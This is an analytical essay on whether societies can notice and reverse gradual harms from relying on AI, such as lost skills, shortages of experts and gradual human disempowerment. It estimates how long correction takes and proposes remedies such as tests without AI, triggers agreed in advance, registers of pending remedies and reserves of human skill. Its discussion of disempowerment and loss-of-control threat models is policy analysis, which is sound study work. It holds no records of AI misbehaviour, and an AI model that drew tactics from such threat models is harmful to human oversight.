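1. AI helps or harms people when they use it, not when a developer makes it more capable.
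2. (Timing) People and organisations take decades to change how they work, however fast AI improves.
3. (Timing) Institutions can notice harms and respond to them in that time.
4. Nobody can predict most of AI's social effects, so preparing to adapt works better than trying to prevent each harm in advance.

Some researchers conclude that people can stay in control of AI without drastic restrictions, by monitoring its use, adapting as problems appear, and building resilience (the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it).

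History gives some support to the second premise. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each expansion of testing had to be safe. For the fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted did not happen.

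Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly correct particular harms after seeing them, but would invest in advance in the ability to do so. They want governments to set up early warning systems, require reports of AI failures and protect whistleblowers before anything goes badly wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and call for serious reform of institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, describe resilience as the most neglected defence, and accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

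The third premise is the weakest, partly because of the second. If organisations take decades to change how they work, they may also take decades to change back. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has become less able to act as veto points have accumulated over decades, and that its efforts to build resilience have been underwhelming. Many people have to agree before a country can change how it examines its students, whereas a student can start using a chatbot for homework without asking anyone.

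### The case against relying on it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system ever seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
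2. AI can gradually replace that work and thought.
3. As it does, people lose both kinds of influence, and losses in one system spread to others. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to shape the law.
4. (Timing) By the time the loss is obvious, people may have too little influence left to reverse it.

If all four are true, societies can't count on correcting the loss after it becomes visible. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice by arguing that economic growth could mask the loss of influence, AI could outpace regulators, and the feedback people normally rely on could break down. For instance, a strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

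*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that governments might fail to respond even to a loss that experts can see, because visible crises take money and attention away from slow problems. Each crisis pulls analysts off long-term work, and some leave for good. Eventually too few remain to rebuild the government's ability to plan, and officials rely on AI instead. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards such as a formal right to contest AI decisions. These figures come from the equations and settings Sahoo chose, so they don't measure how long any real government has.

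*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People threatened by new technology have often fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička thinks resistance may be stronger this time because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

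Jedlička's objection works better for some harms than for others. People who lose their jobs know it and have a reason to organise. Students who learn less because a chatbot did their homework may not feel they have lost anything, and those in the Turkish experiment did not. People can also resist too late or resist the wrong thing. Jedlička himself expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI would organise to defend it.

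The two camps agree that gradual harm could be serious. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, governments should worry more about job losses, inequality and concentrated power than about an AI takeover. They compare their view with Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which describes how many smaller harms could weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence.

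Much therefore depends on whether people could still reverse the loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over a lot of work to AI doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the authority to change the arrangement and something to replace the AI with. Supporting Kulveit and colleagues' fourth premise requires evidence that these options disappear before people use them.

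### How long would correction take?

Nobody has measured the whole correction lag for dependence on AI, but the cases covered so far allow a rough estimate. The table gives estimates, in years, for two harms: students learning less and a profession running short of experts.

| Part of the lag | Students' skills | Supply of experts | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5–2 | 3–11 | Monthly and entrance exams in China; the fall in junior hiring and the loss of Fogbank |
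| Attribution | 1–4 | 1–4 | The Turkish school experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study |
| Decision | 1–4 | 1–4 | California's AI safety law and the American limit on lead in petrol |
| Implementation | 0.3–4 | 0.3–4 | California's law and the European AI Act's rules for high-risk uses |
| Response | 1–3 | 7–35 | An assumed one to three years of reteaching; British submarine design and the ten-year training example |
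| Total | about 4–17 | about 12–58 | |

Tracing the harm to its cause was quickest in Turkey, where the researchers had an answer within about a year. It was slowest in Poland, where the study appeared nearly four years after the AI was introduced and experts still disagree about the cause.

The decision and implementation figures come from rules that don't deal with dependence on AI, so they are only a guide to how fast governments can act. California's law was signed about a year after the veto and took effect less than four months later, while the European requirements may take four years from agreement to enforcement.

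The lower total adds up all the shortest times and the upper total all the longest, so the real lag is probably in between. Some parts can also overlap. For example, a randomised experiment detects a harm and identifies its cause at the same time. But parts can also take longer than their upper figures. Detection took more than ten years for the accountants who relied on software, and attribution took at least 14 years for lead in petrol.

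### How fast is delegation growing?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this shows that AI adoption is unusually fast, because computers were expensive and the survey counts someone who asks a chatbot for an occasional recipe as an adopter. They say AI may have spread much more slowly than computers did when measured by hours of use. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that expects AI to transform society soon, and its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

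Neither side can settle this by counting users. Once 40% of adults use AI, the number of users can double only once more, but the amount of work each user hands over to it can grow for much longer.

The Chinese school records come closer to measuring delegation. Few students in the county had started using AI by mid-2023. By June 2025, about two-thirds of all students were handing over much of their homework to AI, judging by how many finished it suspiciously fast. That took about two years, half the shortest lag in the table.

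That is only one county, and homework is easy to delegate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, because organisations test a tool carefully before relying on it. It is weaker where mistakes have minor ones and nobody needs permission to use the tool. Much of the evidence of missed learning comes from those settings, and some of the students in them will become doctors and engineers.

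AI's capabilities are growing much faster than any of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. At that rate, task length would grow about 10,000-fold in four years.

That figure can't be used to measure the growth of dependence. A model that can do a week's work unaided changes nothing in a hospital until the hospital gives it work. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Still, people may hand over more work as AI improves, which is what happens in the models of skill and delegation.

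### A slow case and a fast case

Two illustrative cases show how much the speed of delegation matters. Suppose people start by handing 5% of some kind of work to AI, and the harm is proportional to the share they hand over. In the slow case, the share doubles every ten years and reaches 80% after 40 years, about as long as electricity took to change factories. In the fast case, it doubles every year and reaches 80% after four. The table shows how much of the work AI would be doing by the time a correction took effect, if the lag began when the share was 5%:

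| Correction lag | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (shortest for students' skills) | 7% | 80% |
| 12 years (shortest for experts) | 11% | nearly all |
| 17 years (longest for students' skills) | 16% | nearly all |
| 58 years (longest for experts) | nearly all | nearly all |

For a self-reinforcing harm, the longest workable delay is about 1.44 doubling times, which is 14.4 years in the slow case and 1.4 years in the fast one. In the slow case, most of the range of delays for students' skills falls within this limit, but only the lowest part of the range for experts does. In the fast case, even a four-year delay is much too long.

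Even in the slow case, a modest margin of safety lowers the limit on the lag to about 4.3 years, and only the very shortest lag for students' skills falls within it. By the same standard, waiting could work with a four-year lag only if dependence took at least 2.8 years to double, and with a 12-year lag only if doubling took at least eight years.

The rule assumes that dependence leads to more dependence, as when people who have lost skill delegate more. If dependence grows only because AI is getting cheaper, the limit may be different. Delegation also can't exceed 100%, so growth would eventually level off even in the fast case. Failure there would mean that people had already handed over nearly everything they were going to by the time the correction arrived. That could still be acceptable if the AI was reliable and people could relearn the work when they needed it.

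Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, their case for gradual correction is stronger for skills that schools can reteach within a few years than for professions that take decades to rebuild. If AI spreads faster than they expect, gradual correction would probably come too late for both.

### How does dependence on AI differ from climate change?

Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air to within a fraction of a part per million, but they have no comparable unit for dependence on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but note that neither has an agreed measure. A wider gap wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since existing safeguards might still be adequate.

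*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes a loss that tests of individual skill could miss, because it can occur even while specialists keep their skills. A public agency might use AI to make clear, consistent and formally correct decisions about benefits, yet have no one available who can explain to an applicant why a rule was framed the way it was. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution": the work still gets done, but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. As with deskilling, the first signs can look like improvement. The argument is philosophical, and Yao doesn't measure how often this happens.

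Dependence can also damage the process of correction. A profession that has lost skill may be worse at noticing the loss, whereas a thermometer works just as well in a warmer world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeating process of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail if information arrives late or action comes at the wrong time. If people delegate all three steps, they may get less practice at each. Yao similarly argues that each successful delegation can remove a chance to learn how to govern delegation.

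If dependence on AI weakens the experts and regulators needed to correct it, correction would take longer as the harm grew. Suppose dependence doubles every five years, which limits the correction lag to 7.2 years. A society that needs four years to correct the problem can still wait for visible harm. If dependence raises that to eight years, waiting no longer works, even though the harm is growing no faster than before.

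Other differences favour waiting. People can switch off an AI system much faster than they can replace the world's power stations. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer within hours.

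Switching off the tool stops the loss of skill, though it doesn't restore what has been lost. Rebuilding the skill may take from a few weeks of practice to several decades of training, still far less than the thousands of years that some carbon dioxide stays in the air. The bigger problem is that dependence makes the tool harder to switch off. A hospital that uses AI as a second opinion can do without it tomorrow, but not once it has stopped employing people who can read scans.

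AI may also help people detect harm sooner. It could search exam results or payroll records every month for signs of lost skill, whereas climate scientists need many years of data to separate a trend from natural variation. But finding a pattern is easier than explaining it, and Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research to an expert standard. People would also need enough skill of their own to check the AI's findings, especially if it reported that dependence on AI was doing no harm.

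### How much evidence should governments wait for?

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on the first danger. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification for restricting people over harm that hasn't happened, especially when a less restrictive option exists. Their example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the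 basis of online banking and shopping.

Their example concerns limits on what companies may release, which is the most intrusive kind of policy. It is a much weaker argument against requiring medical students to pass some exams without AI. That rule does not restrict other users, and a school can drop it the following year if it proves pointless.

One compromise is to start with rules that produce evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that governments should first require AI companies to be open about risks, then use what they learn to write stronger rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this approach looks dangerously naive if, as Amodei forecasts, powerful AI is only one or two years away. Governments rarely finish even the first step that quickly. California's transparency law, for example, took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's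 release.

Transformer's objection concerns AI that escapes human control, where a single failure might be catastrophic. Dependence probably leaves more time to respond, but transparency from AI companies would reveal less about it. A developer can test whether its model is dangerous before releasing it, but can't test whether nurses will still be able to calculate a dose after using the model for five years. Schools, hospitals and employers would have to collect that evidence, and most of them have little reason to look for a problem while the work is going well.

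The case against waiting also has a problem with evidence. If the harm stays invisible until it is irreversible, as Sahoo expects, people can't judge whether the theory is right from years without visible harm. To make the theory testable, its supporters need to name signs that should appear earlier, such as falling scores on tests taken without AI or a shrinking share of decisions that officials can explain. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI, so the two camps agree at least on the need for monitoring.

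Some measures make sense whichever side is right. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) argues that the case for starting to act doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. That is convincing for cheap, reversible steps, such as testing a sample of workers without AI every year. It doesn't settle whether a government should pay employers to train thousands of people for jobs that AI may soon do better. That decision depends much more on good evidence, and a government that hasn't started testing will have very little.

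## What can shorten the delay or make up for it?

Regular tests without AI could show a loss of skill long before an exam or an outage does, but they would shorten only the part of the correction lag spent detecting the problem. People still have to agree on a remedy, avoid ordering it twice, check that it works and cope until it does. Banking, aviation and breast screening have tried ways to do some of this.

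### Testing people without the tool

In wealthy countries, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so a specialist who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and misses too many cancers can go unnoticed for a long time. According to *Look how far we have come*, ordinary audits can need several years of data to show whether a specialist meets national standards.

Britain gets an answer sooner with a test called PERFORMS, which Yan Chen and colleagues describe in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. Everyone who reads screening mammograms there must take part. Twice a year, the scheme offers a set of 60 cases with many more difficult cancers than readers normally see. A similar Australian test takes about two hours, according to *Radiologist Self-training*.

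The test scores are somewhat related to readers' performance in practice. An abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology* (2019) compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored significantly higher than readers who found few and recalled many healthy women. The comparison doesn't show how quickly the test would detect a decline in one reader's performance.

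Employers could test for skill lost to AI in a similar way. Huang and Vishnoi propose "randomized no-AI probe tasks", in which workers do randomly chosen tasks without AI. If workers chose the tasks themselves, they might do the easy ones alone and leave the hard ones to the AI, which would make them look more skilled than they are.

Suppose a department has 20 people who, before they get AI, do 80% of a certain kind of task correctly. Every three months, each of them does 15 randomly chosen tasks without AI, for a total of 300. If the department also tested 300 tasks before the AI arrived, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. To detect a fall to 75% as reliably, it would need about 1,100 tasks each time. It would need even more if some people lost much more skill than others. Fifteen tasks are far too few to judge one person's skill.

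By the same arithmetic, a decline is hard to detect from routine work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point drop reported in the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after. The study had 795 before and 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

A score may fall for reasons other than AI. To find out whether AI is the cause, a hospital group could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its departments a year before the rest, and test both halves.

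Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% significance level, a department whose skill hasn't changed has a 2.5% chance of seeming to get worse in each round. Over five years of quarterly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, if the rounds are independent. Acting only if a repeat test also shows a decline cuts that chance to about 1%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a real ten-point fall in any one round from about 80% to 65%.

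People may rehearse for a test or try harder than usual. Unannounced checks during normal work make this more difficult. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors who use AI to write up their appointments should write their own version of 1 in 20 notes before looking at the AI's. These notes are meant to catch what the AI leaves out, but would also provide a sample of the doctor's unaided work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* recommends AI-free qualifying rounds for elite programmers, mainly because they select people who have kept their skills. Exams like these, which decide people's careers, may do little for everyone else unless people practise more because they know the exam is coming.

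### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

After a test reveals a problem, people can argue for years about what to do, but they can save time by agreeing in advance which result will trigger which action. Bank regulators tried something close to this after the 2008 crisis with the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and can absorb losses. Regulators make banks hold more of it when lending grows dangerously fast and let them hold less when trouble comes, so that they can take losses and keep lending. The buffer is meant to counter the usual cycle, in which rules weaken during booms.

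The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a guiding formula that compares the ratio of credit to national income with its long-term trend. Under the formula, the buffer starts to rise when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) when the ratio is 10 points above trend. Regulators don't have to follow the formula, and about half of those surveyed in 2019 looked at a wider range of measures and relied on expert judgement, according to the Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022).

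Regulators were much better at releasing the buffer than at building it. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, only six of the committee's 27 member jurisdictions had a buffer above zero, and two more had announced one. In the first quarter of 2020, seven of these eight cut or cancelled theirs. The design made releasing the buffer easier, because banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase while a cut applies immediately, as the Reserve Bank of Australia explains in *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020).

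The buffers were small, however. In the euro area they came to 0.1% of risk-weighted assets before the pandemic, according to GlobalCapital's *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year*. *With a little help from my friends* (2020), on the blog Bank Underground, estimates that banks worldwide held about $73 billion because of the buffer at the end of 2019, and that regulators had released $64 billion of it by mid-2020. It calculates that the release could support up to $530 billion of new lending. The Basel Committee's evidence that releasing the buffer helped lending was weaker than its evidence for other cuts in capital requirements, perhaps because so few countries had a buffer to release.

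Low use of the buffer doesn't prove that regulators missed the warning signs, since some said that lending in their countries didn't justify one and others preferred different tools. But the buffer was designed for a lending boom that ends in a crash, and every release up to 2022 was a response to another kind of shock, such as the pandemic, so nobody had yet tested it for its intended purpose.

A trigger also needs someone with the authority to act on it. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their financial stability committees had stronger governance and fewer agencies to coordinate.

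Many regulators now rely less on spotting danger in time and require banks to hold some capital buffer even in normal conditions, partly because the data arrive late. Britain was the first to do this, and 17 countries in the European Economic Area have followed with a similar approach, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge "positive neutral" approach to countercyclical capital buffers*.

A hospital could decide in advance how to respond if doctors lose skill. For example, if doctors' unaided scores fell by ten points in two tests in a row, they would do half their cases without AI until the scores recovered. Someone outside the department should choose the test cases, since managers who wanted to avoid triggering this rule might pick easy ones. The ten-point threshold would be a guess at first, so the hospital should set a date to reconsider it.

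### Counting the remedies already under way

A trigger can go off again while the first remedy is still taking effect. To avoid ordering the same remedy twice, a government could keep a register that lists the remedies under way for each harm, how much each should achieve and when. It could then respond only to the gap it expects to remain once those remedies have taken effect, as a Smith predictor does.

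Suppose a profession is short of 30 experts. A new visa should bring in 10, later retirement should keep 5 and a training programme should produce 15. If all three remedies are certain to work, a ministry should plan for no more experts, though it might plan for another 30 if it looked only at vacancies. If the training programme has only a 60% chance of going ahead, the ministry should count on 9 people from it instead of 15 and plan for another 6.

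Bank regulators already announce increases in the countercyclical capital buffer with their starting dates. The Czech central bank, for instance, has decided to raise its buffer to 1.5% on 1 July 2027, as Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*. Tracking pending changes also lets regulators cancel them. After the Brexit referendum in 2016, the Bank of England withdrew an increase to 0.5% that had not yet taken effect.

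The US government publishes a list, usually twice a year, of the rules its agencies are preparing. The list is organised by agency and doesn't total what different rules should achieve for the same harm. Publishing that total may not be enough, since beer game players who could see everyone's stock still neglected the beer they had ordered but not yet received. A stronger measure would require anyone proposing a new remedy to first subtract the expected effects of those already pending.

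A register can also make people complacent if it lists remedies that never take effect, such as the American limits on bankers' bonuses. An entry should therefore lapse unless the responsible agency can show progress.

### Smaller steps and scheduled reviews

If nobody knows how strong a remedy should be, a government can start with a small one and adjust it later. The Bank of England set its normal buffer at 1% in 2016 and decided in 2019 to raise it to 2%. Starting small limits the damage from a bad first guess, but a small remedy may be too weak for a harm that is growing fast.

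A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws that required legislators to review government agencies or close them. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and money. Renewal can also become routine. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect after 2000.

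Agencies often review their regulations, but the reviews don't always change much. In 2007 the GAO found that nine American agencies had completed more than 1,300 reviews since 2001. Reviews that agencies chose to do led to changes more often than reviews required by law, which usually led to none. This may be because required reviews are a formality, or because agencies choose to review rules they already know are faulty.

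Even a serious review may not show whether a rule worked. The Basel Committee had trouble separating the effects of its rules from those of the huge government support during the pandemic, and its 2022 review made no recommendations. Introducing a rule in some places before others would make its effects easier to measure.

The review also has to come after the results. If a rule changes how doctors train and training takes ten years, a three-year sunset clause would end the rule seven years before the first doctors trained under it qualified. An early review could still check enrolment and trainees' test scores. If the harm is hard to reverse, it may be safer to require a review but keep the rule in force until legislators vote to end it.

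### Keeping some human capacity in reserve

A reserve helps people cope with a delay they can't shorten. Schwarcz (2018) argues in *Regulating Complacency* that financial regulation can only partly overcome human error, so it should also limit the damage when it fails. For skills, that means keeping enough people in practice to take over from AI.

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that doctors similarly do a minimum amount of work without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from Europe's transplant society, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that American hospitals are starting to adopt safeguards for physicians' skills.

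There is little evidence on how much practice people need, or what kind. Hand-flying in good weather with every display working would mostly exercise manual control, which the pilots in Casner's study had kept, and would do little for the mental skills that had declined. If AI did cause the Polish doctors' decline, doing nearly half their cases without AI did not prevent it.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that systems that assign work should occasionally give people tasks that the AI would otherwise do. Junior staff would get tasks at the edge of their ability, with less help from AI as they improved. The paper also warns against asking people to approve AI decisions too often, because they may start approving them without checking them.

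Some software developers set aside a whole day to work without AI. The head of the software project HTMX has ordered his team to do this on Fridays. On his website, No AI Fridays, he argues that if AI makes people so much more productive, giving it up for one day a week shouldn't be difficult. But the better AI gets, the more output is lost. A day without AI reduces the week's output by about 4% if AI raises daily output by 25%, and by about 13% if AI triples it. Companies that skip the practice would gain an advantage over those that keep it up, so a profession may need a common rule or public funding.

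A fixed day may not be the most efficient choice either. Heydari simulated a workflow in which people had time to review only some of the AI's work and improved their skills by reviewing it. Assigning reviews based on people's current skills worked better than the best fixed timetable, and a simple priority rule achieved nearly all of that gain. An employer would have to test people regularly to use such a rule.

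Employers could also make delegation slightly less attractive, for example by asking people to attempt a task before they see the AI's answer. Huang and Vishnoi model this as a penalty on each delegated task. In their standard example, the person eventually loses all their skill. Solving the equations again with a penalty of 0.05, a fifth of the AI's average error, leaves the person with full skill instead. No one has tested whether such a small penalty would work on real people.

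### Which remedy suits which delay?

Shortening one part of the lag may not help much if the other parts are long. By the earlier estimates, even an instant decision would leave a lag of 3 to 13 years for students' skills and 11 to 54 years for a shortage of experts. A trigger is therefore most useful when tests detect the harm early and the remedy works quickly.

| Source of the delay | Remedy | Works best when | Main way it fails |
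|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is hard to see | Regular tests without AI | A short test resembles the real work | People rehearse, or managers choose easy tasks |
| People can see the harm but don't act | A trigger agreed in advance | The measure is reliable and one body has authority | The measure misses an unfamiliar danger |
| Remedies take years to arrive | A register of pending remedies | Several bodies are responding to the same harm | It counts remedies that never arrive |
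| Nobody knows how strong the remedy should be | Small steps with scheduled reviews | Results arrive before the review | Renewal becomes routine |
| Lost capacity takes too long to rebuild | A reserve of people in practice | Failures are sudden and serious | People practise only the easy parts, or budget cuts end the practice |
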